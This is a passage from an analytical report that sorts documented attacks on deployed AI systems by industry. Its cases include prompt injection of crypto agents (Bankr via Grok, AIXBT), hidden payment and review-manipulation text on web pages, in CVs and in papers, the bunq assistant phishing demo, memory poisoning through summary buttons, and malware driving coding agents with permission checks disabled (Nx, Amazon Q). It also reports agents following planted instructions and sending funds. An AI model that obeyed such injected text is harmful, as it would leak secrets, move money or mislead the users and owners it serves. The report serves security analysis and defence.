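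Attackers may not even need their targets to share a supplier. One seller offered Lan an altered phone for 1,650 yuan and claimed that every app installed on it would skip the face check. That is a sales pitch, but the principle is plausible. The deception happens on the phone, before any supplier's model judges the picture, so it can work against every app that trusts the phone's camera. A supplier that learns to recognise injected video can still stop the attack for all its customers at once.

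Attackers target banks and government offices for what these institutions can hand over, but they use general-purpose tools. A count of only the forgers' customers would therefore make face-check attacks look heavily concentrated in particular industries, while a count of only the forgers would make them look indiscriminate.

### Why these attacks are recorded as ordinary fraud

Criminal law mostly has no separate offence of deceiving a face-matching model, so prosecutors charge people with other offences. In the ABN AMRO case, the charges were fraud, forging documents and using stolen personal details. In Shanghai, the people who beat the face checks were found guilty of infringing citizens' personal information. A lawyer whom Lan interviewed had suggested a charge of damaging a computer information system, which would have marked the case as an attack on a machine. In Guangzhou, people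 who had helped others make fake face-check videos with AI were convicted of illegally selling personal information, according to BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users*. A search of court records for attacks on AI systems could easily miss all of these cases.

The victims' own records have a similar gap. When a forged face passes the identity check, the bank's system logs a verified new customer. The trouble appears later, perhaps as an unpaid loan or a complaint about stolen money, and the fraud department may never find out how the customer passed the check. Luck played a large part in exposing the known cases. ABN AMRO noticed a man's face beside a woman's document, a software glitch exposed the Spanish suspect, and prosecutors were already pursuing customers of the Shanghai forgers for something else. More careful forgers have probably gone unnoticed.

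AI incident databases that rely on the news also depend on how reporters describe a crime. When the ABN AMRO verdict came out, NOS ran a headline about a man who had forged photos to open bank accounts, while De Stentor's headline mentioned deepfakes. A monitor that scans for references to AI is more likely to pick up De Stentor's story. This approach can also let in weaker material. The OECD entry *AI Misuse Leads to Biometric Data Leaks and Identity Fraud in China* (2026) is based largely on a television programme in which experts demonstrated how criminals could copy fingerprints and faces. The OECD monitor's stated reason for the label begins with the fact that the article "explicitly mentions AI".

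The OECD monitor includes the Nanjing theft and lists financial services as an affected industry. However, its explanation for including the theft identifies the attacker's face-swapping software as the AI system involved. Anyone counting attacks on AI systems would have to read the entry closely to see that the attacker targeted the financial platform's face recognition.

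## AI agents that can move money: cryptocurrency bots and bank assistants

Anyone who can influence an AI agent that controls funds may be able to make it send them money directly, whereas a fraudster who fools a bank's face check still has to turn the new account into money. The known thefts of this kind all involve cryptocurrency, and the best-known case at a bank is a demonstration by researchers.

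### Systems that pay and systems that advise

Anyone who can use a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the wallet's funds. Developers can give an AI agent this power so that it sends money without asking anyone, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offers a toolkit called AgentKit for building such agents. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a weakness that let an attacker's text trigger transfers with no built-in step for a person to confirm them. Coinbase accepted the finding, which was a proof of concept.

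An assistant that only looks things up and answers questions can't send money. An attacker who deceives it can put a misleading answer on a customer's screen, but the customer must then act on it. If an agent has its own wallet, the attacker may need to deceive only the agent.

### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. On March 18, 2025, it sent an attacker about 55 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network), worth roughly $100,000. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the money came from a "simulation wallet" that AIXBT used to build model portfolios.

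It is unclear whether the attacker deceived the model or broke into its control panel. The person who runs AIXBT, known as 0rxbt, called the attack a "dashboard access hack" and said nobody had manipulated the agent. But AIXBT sent the money after receiving two "malicious replies", and The Block's reporter thought the attacker had coaxed it through social media posts. No detailed technical account was available at the time.

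Both versions could be true if the intruder used the dashboard to feed AIXBT the replies. The model would then have followed hostile instructions, but they would have come through a channel it was supposed to obey. This seems the most likely explanation, and it fits the team's response, which was to pause the dashboard, change servers and move the keys. However, 0rxbt had a reason to prefer the break-in explanation. AIXBT's token fell more than 21% that day, and investors might forgive a stolen login more easily than a bot that strangers can persuade to send them money.

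In either case, this was an attack on a deployed AI system, because the dashboard was part of the system, but it is weaker evidence about prompt injection. Adversa AI nevertheless lists AIXBT and ElizaOS, a framework for building cryptocurrency agents, among platforms where basic prompt injections caused financial losses. The ElizaOS example may come from an experiment rather than a theft. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an experiment in which Patlan and colleagues corrupted the stored memory of ElizaOS agents and could make them carry out unauthorised transactions.

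### The Bankr theft and a disputed gift

The evidence is better for a theft in May 2026. Bankr is a service whose bot trades cryptocurrency in response to written requests, including posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it had created one for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Bankr's bot acted on requests posted by Grok's account, so anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could spend the money in the wallet.

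CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that the attacker first obtained wider transfer rights for the wallet, then sent Grok a message that reportedly contained a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok decoded it and published the result, which Bankr's bot treated as a command. The bot sent the attacker 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth about $174,000 according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

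The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, and Bankr attributed it to prompt injection. The attacker deleted the original message, so the claim that it was in Morse code relies on other people's posts about it. Grok did nothing unusual for a chatbot, since people often ask it to decode things. The mistake was letting Bankr's agent treat Grok's public replies as payment orders. An earlier version of the agent had ignored posts from Grok for this reason, but the developers left that protection out when they rewrote the agent.

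The attacker returned about 80% of the money. A group representing DRB holders told BeInCrypto that he offered to return it only after the community had found out his personal details.

The theft passes the victim and method tests for sector targeting. The attacker wanted a wallet with money in it, and the method depended on how Bankr grants transfer rights. However, a database that listed Grok's maker as the victim would still classify the case under technology.

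Another large loss is harder to classify as an attack. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* includes an agent, Lobstar Wilde, that gave tokens worth about $250,000 to someone who had told it a sympathetic story. The agent appears to have misplaced the decimal point and sent about a thousand times the $250 or so it intended. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) seems to describe the same event, but presents it as a bot's mistake. If the story was a lie, this was an attack, but the apparent software error accounts for nearly all of the loss.

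### Web pages that ask agents to pay

In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler reported finding hidden payment instructions on live websites. One site posed as documentation for programming software. Text invisible to human visitors told AI agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, which was fake. The agents could pay by card or send 0.0012 ether to the attacker's wallet.

Nobody has shown that an agent paid. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* notes that the wallet had received money, but in amounts larger than the price on the page, possibly from earlier scams. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* confirms that none of the payments matched that price. Some victims could have paid by card, which would not appear on the blockchain. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent made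 it, because the site also showed the fake offer to human programmers.

*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in the OECD's incident monitor, goes further than the evidence in stating that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses" and classing the harm as realised.

Zscaler also tested its own agent on the page with 26 language models. The agent could make simulated payments and had no spending limit. It paid when running on four of the models: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. The test shows that the trick can work on some models, although many real agents would have a spending limit or need a person's approval. A Zscaler executive told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to stay within such limits.

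The fake licence was one of ten similar lures that Zscaler linked to the same attacker. Judging by their names, the others covered things like limited-edition trainers, restaurant bookings and visa applications. The attacker seems to have targeted any agent that could spend money, whatever its owner's industry.

A separate site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attacker used hidden text on the site to instruct AI models to rank it as the official one. This attacker did choose an industry, but in order to target the people who would follow the link, and the AI system deceived could have been any search assistant. In Zscaler's tests, two of the 26 models accepted the fake site at least once, and none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site.

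More capable models resist many of these tricks. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a paper on protecting wallets, reports a small experiment in which two Anthropic models operated a wallet on a test network. Each model faced six tasks with a hidden trap.

| Trap | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Fake invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Promotion for a fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
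| Demand for an extra fee | Traded without paying it | Declined the whole task |
| Token giveaway designed to empty the wallet | Declined | Tried to comply |
| Request to hand over ownership | Declined | Tried to comply |
| Fake service for moving tokens between blockchains | Proposed a deposit | Proposed a deposit |

The models fell for the trap in four of the twelve trials, but no money left the wallet. A safety filter blocked Haiku's two attempts, and a fixed list of approved recipients was enough to stop the deposits. The researchers had told the models that they were on a test network, which may have made them less likely to fall for it.

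### The bunq demonstration

Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant in its app. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how they turned the assistant into a channel for phishing. They work for Blue41, which sells security for AI systems, and they tested the assistant while helping bunq secure it.

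They sent €0.02 to a target account and put an instruction to the assistant in the payment description. Nothing happened until the customer asked about recent transactions. The app then passed the transaction records, including the description, to the language model. The model followed the instruction and showed the customer a request to log in again, which looked as if it came from the bank. Because the assistant can see the account, such a message can mention real transactions.

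The payment description is an unusual way into an AI system. Payers use it for invoice numbers or notes about the rent, so a bank can't simply refuse text from strangers. Anyone who knows an account number can send a payment with a description, and the recipient normally can't decline it. The text then becomes part of the bank's own records, where an assistant will read it during routine work. Other industries also let outsiders write in their records, for example through support requests, but that text seldom arrives with a payment. Searches of public web pages can't find text in bank records, so the low rate of hidden instructions on banking sites is weak evidence about the risk.

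Sending the text to 100,000 customers in transfers of €0.02 each would cost €2,000, plus any bank charges. The attacker would also need the customers' account numbers and an account to send the money from. Most people would reveal their name to a bank by using their own account, but a fraudster with accounts in other people's names, like the man who opened 47 of them at ABN AMRO, would run less risk of being identified.

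Bunq's existing filters against hostile instructions caught a crude version of the attack but missed one that resembled an ordinary payment description, because the text became dangerous only after the assistant combined it with other data. Blue41 discussed remedies with the bank, including keeping descriptions away from the model when it doesn't need them and restricting the links the assistant can show. Vissers and Van hamme report that the changes fixed the problem.

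Nobody lost money, and we can't tell from the demonstration how many customers would have believed the message. If criminals used the same method, it would be a sector-targeted attack, because the method depends on how bank payments work.

### The Indian payment thefts

In November 2026, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, warned that attackers were using AI to make unauthorised payments. The run of thefts from Indian financial companies late that year could easily be mistaken for attacks on AI. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that the attackers changed business records or approval arrangements and then let the normal payment process run. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) explains that such a payment can pass the usual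 checks because someone has already altered the records behind it.

The attackers used AI as a tool, through publicly available hacking software whose AI agents look for weaknesses, adapt the attack when blocked and work on several tasks in parallel. CERT-In said that in one campaign against Indian financial firms, this cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre, a body under the home ministry, said the attackers often got in through an unpatched program or a badly configured server.

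None of these warnings, as reported, mentions a victim's AI system. A theft would also count as an attack on AI if the attackers had changed records to mislead an AI model that a company used to approve payments. CERT-In has not named the victims, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened, but the evidence supports classing the thefts as AI-enabled attacks on ordinary software.

Attackers chose the financial industry deliberately, at least in the campaign that CERT-In calls Crafty Falcon. Its targets included lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026). These thefts would therefore count as attacks on finance but not on financial AI.

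### Why the thefts are in cryptocurrency

The cluster contains only two or three cases: AIXBT, Bankr and perhaps Lobstar Wilde. Fortune (2026) reports 207 attacks on cryptocurrency in six months of 2026, so a few thefts from AI agents in that industry would be unsurprising even if attackers had no particular interest in agents. Blockchain transfers are also public, which makes thefts hard to hide.

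A common explanation for these attacks is that the payments can't be reversed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI agents in commerce, describes prompt injection as especially serious in finance because it can trigger irreversible transactions. On most blockchains, no institution can cancel a transfer, so to get the money back the victim has to persuade or catch the thief. But most of the money from the Bankr theft was returned, reportedly after the DRB community had identified the attacker. Bank transfers can also be nearly as final in practice. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) reports that in the Indian thefts, criminals quickly moved or withdrew the money through accounts at several banks. Irreversible payments make theft more profitable, but attackers don't seem to require them.

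Access rights probably matter more than whether a payment can be delayed or recalled. AIXBT could send ether and Bankr's bot could send tokens without a person's approval, whereas the bunq attack would have needed a customer to fall for the message. A good test would be a bank assistant that could make payments the bank could still delay or recall. If thieves targeted that assistant anyway, access would be the better explanation.

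## Hidden instructions from job applicants, paper authors and advertisers

Many of those who try to manipulate an industry's AI are job applicants, researchers submitting papers and companies promoting their products. They don't need to break into the AI system, because it is supposed to read what they send. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on protecting software that screens CVs, points out that in hiring, the person being judged supplies the material used to judge them.

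### Hidden text in CVs

Many employers use a language model to score or rank CVs against the job description. An applicant can add text that the software reads but a recruiter doesn't see, such as white letters on a white background or one-point type.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment platform hireEZ for text that a person could not see. They then used a language model to check whether someone had hidden the text to manipulate screening, and flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

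Zhang and colleagues call this a lower bound, but their checks suggest that the main detector flagged slightly too many CVs. They ran a second detector on 62,029 of the CVs and inspected samples by hand. Their results imply about 724 real cases in that group, or 1.17%, whereas the main detector had flagged 1.28%. Both detectors could also have missed some cases. The researchers found none in 100 CVs that both had cleared, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if the rate were 1%.

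In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text contained no instructions, only a list of skills, invented experience or sentences copied from the job advertisement. This is closer to an evasion attack than to prompt injection, because the applicant alters an input so that the software misjudges it. Only about 140 CVs (0.07%) contained a command to an AI system. Two general-purpose detectors of prompt injection look for commands, so they caught only 5% and 7% of known cases.

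Hiding text in CVs is also older than AI screening. In one of the two hireEZ datasets, between 0.6% and 0.8% of CVs from 2019 to 2023 had hidden text, and the early cases probably targeted keyword-matching software. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

By contrast, the Duke University press release *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) describes a fast-growing trend, citing a sevenfold rise in the number of CVs with hidden instructions between July 2024 and November 2025. Over the same months, the share of CVs with such instructions in the other hireEZ dataset fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. Both figures can be right only if the platform was handling about ten times as many CVs by the end.

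The hiring platform Greenhouse found hidden text in 1% of the CVs it processed in the first half of 2025, according to Entrepreneur. The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds it in about 10% of the CVs it scans with AI, or roughly 100,000 a year. Its head of AI told The Independent that the percentage of all its CVs containing hidden text was probably in single digits.

In a Greenhouse survey of American job seekers, 41% admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters (Fortune, 2025). This could be consistent with hidden text appearing in 1% of CVs if those people used it in only about one application in 40. Some respondents may also have been thinking of ordinary, visible keywords.

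### Whether hidden text helps an applicant

Zhang and colleagues had no record of who was hired, and they chose not to test the hidden text on working screening systems. The best evidence of an effect comes from an experiment in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Two models ranked ten invented candidates for an IT support job. One candidate's CV included either a sentence of praise or a command to rank that candidate above everyone else. The table shows how many places the candidate rose on average.

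| Candidate with the added text | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same experience as the other nine | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 years' experience, in a mixed group | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 years' experience, in a mixed group | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. The gain with DeepSeek-V3.2 was close to that maximum, which means the model put the manipulated CV at or near the top almost every time. In the mixed group, half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. A less experienced candidate would normally come about eighth, so a rise of 6.5 places means finishing first or second. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems an understatement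 for this model.

The advantage shrinks as other candidates copy the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally matched candidates, the advantage almost vanished when about 80% of them used the trick.

These results may not apply to real hiring. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. Commercial screening software often sorts a CV into fields such as skills and education before scoring it, and this step may discard a stray command. The experiment also tested praise and commands, whereas most real applicants hide keywords.

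In Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*, recruiters say that hidden text doesn't influence hiring software and can backfire, though they have an interest in discouraging the practice. Some applicants say hidden text worked for them, but they can't know why they got an interview. Hidden text can fool a model that reads the whole CV, but nobody has shown how often this changes a real hiring decision.

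Applicants target hiring software, but the employer's industry seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues sorted CVs by the applicant's line of work and found broadly similar rates of flagged CVs across fields. Technology had the most flagged CVs (459), mainly because it had more applicants; its rate was close to average. If recruitment counts as an industry, these attacks pass the method test for sector targeting, because applicants write the hidden text for screening software. Applicants who send such CVs to a hospital do so because it has a vacancy, not because it provides medical care.

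### Requests for praise in research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) revealed that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The papers were on arXiv, a public archive where researchers often post work before peer review, in which other specialists judge whether it should be published.

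*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Most of the instructions asked for a positive review, a recommendation to accept the paper, or both. Three papers had a longer version that listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Several authors used identical wording, which suggests they copied it from one another or from social media.

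The true number could be much higher. Researchers often upload a paper's source files to arXiv, where anyone can search them, but papers under review at a conference are usually confidential. The 18 papers are therefore mostly ones where somebody forgot to remove the text before posting. Lin found no examples in four archives used by other fields, so the practice may have been concentrated in computer science.

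Publishers had no common policy on reviewers' use of AI. Lin notes that Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in July 2025 that hiding a request for a favourable review in a paper was scientific misconduct. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers found "a handful" of cases among papers they had already accepted, but let those papers stand because the conference was about a week away.

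The rules for 2026 are stricter. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, organisers can reject every paper an author has submitted if one contains prompt injection, even if some of its authors didn't know about it. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also prohibits prompt injection in its *Main Track Handbook* (2026).

In tests, the instructions often worked:

- Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, describes uploading 100 altered papers to the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which followed the hidden instructions 78% of the time.
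- Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, tested about 500 accepted ICML papers. Instructions in English, Japanese and Chinese changed scores and decisions substantially, but Arabic ones had little effect.
- Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, refined their wording against a simulated reviewer and often obtained full marks.
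- *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found large differences between models. With the text at the end of the paper, Gemini-3-Flash raised its score for 91% of papers it had originally rated low, while OpenAI's GPT-5 models were much more resistant.

The wording of the reviewer's own request matters too. When Lin asked a model specifically for criticism, the hidden text made no difference.

The best evidence from real peer review comes from conference organisers, who used the same technique to catch reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML hid text in every paper submitted for 2026, instructing any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. ICML drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. Any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being drawn, so a review containing both phrases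 was almost certainly written with AI.

The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted to the conference. Real reviewers' AI tools had therefore followed hidden instructions hundreds of times. Getting a tool to add a harmless phrase is probably easier than getting it to reverse a verdict, but an author's hidden request for praise would have reached the same tools.

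### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some websites have a button for summarising the page with AI. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using these buttons to plant recommendations in people's AI assistants.

Many assistants accept links that contain a pre-written request, so clicking the button opens the reader's own assistant with the text already entered. The text asks for a summary, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants also have a memory that stores facts and preferences for later conversations. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

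This attack poisons the assistant's memory. It is hard for an assistant to detect because the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it. A filter that checks web pages more strictly may not help.

Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. The practice spread partly because free tools generate the buttons, so a website owner only has to install a plugin.

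These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many later recommendations changed. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant, no longer occurred.

The companies that planted the instructions came from the 14 industries, but the systems they attacked were general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in its incident monitor, lists healthcare and finance as the industries concerned, so a reader could easily conclude that someone had attacked hospitals' and banks' AI systems. The entry also attributes the prompts to over 50 companies instead of 31 and treats the harm as having occurred.

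Companies also plant promotional text directly on web pages, where Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 instructions promoting products or content.

### A scam advertisement written for an AI reviewer

Advertising platforms use AI to check whether advertisements break their rules. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a web page that seems to have been written to pass such a check. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement and told the AI reviewer to approve it too.

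Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believed it was the first real example of its kind. It knew of no confirmed case of the technique working against a deployed advertisement checker. The page passes the method test for sector targeting because its text would be useless against most other AI systems. The advertiser used the same technique as job applicants do, but was running a scam.

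### Attack, cheating or marketing

Some of the researchers who hid requests for praise said they were trying to catch lazy reviewers. One of them, interviewed anonymously for the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), compared the tactic to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals food, since it harms only people who break the rules. An earlier paper by this researcher had been rejected after what looked like an AI-written review, and the editors had not found another reviewer.

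ICML rejects this defence by comparing the hidden request to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even if the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. Lin adds that a real trap would not benefit the author. It could, for example, be an instruction for the model to review a different paper.

A request for praise also can't work as a trap, because the resulting review looks like any other favourable review and the author has no reason to complain about it. The grievance may have been real, but asking for praise was suited to getting a paper accepted. The interviewed author accepted that a neutral instruction might have been safer, but thought a reviewer would notice it and work around it. ICML's random phrases show that a trap can be both neutral and hard to notice.

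Neutral traps, such as those NeurIPS used in 2026, can also cause trouble. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, noticed hidden text in a paper and initially rejected it because he thought the authors were cheating. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper.

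Job applicants have a somewhat better excuse, since few of them know how an employer's software works, and some see hidden text as a way to make the process fairer. Hiding a list of real skills is also less serious than inventing experience. Some applicants may not know the text is there. Tianlong Chen, a researcher on the hireEZ study, told Kingery that applicants may have used templates that already contained it. Such a CV would not be an attack, because nobody meant to deceive the software.

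The makers of the button tools call their product a growth hack, like getting websites to rank higher in search results. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that keeps showing people advertisements they didn't agree to. The comparison is fair, because someone who clicks a button for a summary has not agreed to a lasting change in what their assistant recommends. Microsoft does have reasons to prefer the harsher label, since it sells both an assistant and security products.

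The same act can be cheating or marketing and also an attack on an AI system. Cheating means breaking the rules of a competition, marketing describes a motive, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave. By that definition, most of these cases are attacks, though many are minor. Unit 42 rates manipulation of hiring and reviews as medium severity and the scam advertisement as high, because the advertisement could cost people money.

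### How the choice of label changes the count

The number of incidents depends heavily on which of these texts one includes.

| Who planted the text | All planted texts | Texts with an instruction to an AI system | Known to have worked in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants (hireEZ sample) | 2,030 | About 140 | 0 |
| Authors of research papers | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Companies with AI buttons | Over 50 | Over 50 | 0 |
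| Scam advertiser | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ICML 2026 organisers | About 25,000 | About 25,000 | 795 |

Excluding the organisers' texts, the total is about 2,100 planted texts. About 210 of these contain instructions, and none has a confirmed effect. The organisers' figure is estimated from their statement that 497 papers were about 2% of submissions. An automated scan for hidden instructions would find far more of the organisers' traps than attempts to cheat and, like Auer, would have difficulty telling the two apart.

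Incident databases can count many cases as one incident. The AI Incident Database does this with Nikkei Asia's 17 papers, and the OECD monitor does it with Microsoft's whole study. If databases instead counted every manipulated document, hiring would have far more incidents than any other industry. Greenhouse handles about 300 million CVs a year, so if 1% were manipulated, that platform alone would have 3 million incidents. The face-check frauds and cryptocurrency thefts would be a tiny share of the total, although those attackers are known to have succeeded. Comparisons between industries should therefore count manipulation by applicants, authors and advertisers separately from theft and fraud, and report attempts separately from successes.

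## Attacks on AI coding tools and the software industry

Technology firms account for a third of the incidents in Adversa AI's small list, but that share can't show whether attackers prefer them. Three attacks on software suppliers in 2025 and 2026 are more informative because they are unusually well documented in public. All three began with ordinary weaknesses in how the suppliers released their software, and AI played a different part in each.

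### What a coding agent can reach

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes, tests and runs software for a programmer. It needs to read the company's source code, and it often works with the programmer's own permissions. A programmer's computer tends to hold passwords and keys for databases, cloud services and the sites where the company publishes its software. An agent that can run commands can usually find these, even if nobody meant to give it access to them.

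Attackers know that developers' computers hold access keys. In 2026 they tampered with Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the malware collected keys to Amazon's cloud, the code-hosting site GitHub and Anthropic's AI models, among other services.

Coding agents also read a lot of text written by strangers. Programmers build most software from packages, which are reusable pieces of code that other people publish online. To fix one error, an agent may read a package's documentation, a bug report and a stranger's suggested fix, any of which could contain an indirect prompt injection. PyPI, the main public repository for packages in the Python programming language, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

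Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has acknowledged weaknesses of this kind in its tools. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes prompt injection through malicious files. The danger was greater because the assistants could run some commands without asking the programmer. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let a stranger's project run commands as soon as a programmer opened it and agreed to trust it. Neither notice is evidence that an attacker used these vulnerabilities.

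Criminals have used similar methods, though. Sophos describes a campaign called SANDWORM_MODE that used at least 19 packages with names similar to popular programming tools. The packages installed a hostile add-on for the programmer's AI assistant. Hidden instructions then got the assistant to fetch passwords and keys and send them to the attackers.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q is AWS's coding assistant. AWS keeps the code for its VS Code extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that the company's automated build system held a GitHub key with overly broad permissions. The security blog mbgsec (2025) adds that an attacker exploited a weakness in the build system to read the key from its memory.

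The attacker used the key to add code to the repository on July 13. AWS included it in a public release on July 17 (Toulas, 2025, *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*). The code was meant to start Q's command-line agent and tell it to wipe the computer and delete the owner's cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). The attacker did not have to write a program that worked on every kind of machine, because the agent would work out the commands.

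Nobody is known to have lost data. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, while Toulas mentions reports that it did run but caused no harm. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives a figure of more than 964,000 installations for the extension, but this is a running total, not the number of people who received the altered version. The OECD monitor's entry, *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, but if AWS is right, the attacker's syntax error prevented it.

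The wiping commands planted in Amazon's AI coding agent didn't work, which may have been deliberate. The attacker told a reporter that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. Someone who only wanted to embarrass Amazon had a reason to plant faulty code.

The altered version was available for six days before security researchers alerted AWS on July 23. AWS published a notice that evening, after 404 Media broke the story. McLaughlin, writing for The Information, reports that the attacker wanted to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened, and concludes that Amazon failed the test. Outsiders could check much of the story. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* used an archive of public GitHub activity to recover a deleted complaint that the attacker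 had posted on the morning of July 13, calling Q deceptive.

The AI was the target here, because the attacker tried to use a deployed assistant to harm its users. The attack passes the method test for sector targeting, since the instruction could only have worked against an AI system able to delete files or cloud resources. But the attacker seems to have had a grudge against one product, not a particular interest in the software industry.

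### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a set of free packages for building and testing software, with about 6 million installations a week. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, Strumpflohner traces the attack to an automated check on the titles of proposed changes. The check handled titles unsafely, so an attacker could put commands in a title and make GitHub's servers run them with the project's permissions.

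The Nx team had several days' warning. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that the security researcher Adnan Khan pointed out the weakness on social media on August 21, about six hours after the team introduced it. The team tried to remove it the next day, but the vulnerable version remained accessible. The attacker used it on August 24 to steal the key for publishing Nx packages, and released versions containing malware on August 26.

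The malware gathered passwords and keys from each programmer's computer and used the programmer's own GitHub account to post them in a public repository. It also checked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission checks turned off and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls this the first documented case of malware using such tools for reconnaissance and theft.

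The AI tools gave the attacker little help. The security firm Wiz collected data on more than a thousand of the victims, and its report *s1ngularity's Aftermath* says that about half had at least one of the three tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default limits on folder access blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned harmless files. The attacker rewrote the request twice, and one version, which presented the job as authorised security testing, prompted refusals.

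The AI tools delivered files in under a quarter of cases. These roughly 20,000 files contained fewer than 100 working secrets, while the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000. The malware's conventional code must have found nearly all the rest.

More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed in this way. Someone then used the leaked GitHub keys to make over 6,700 private repositories public. These belonged to at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of them organisations. In a third round, two accounts published more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

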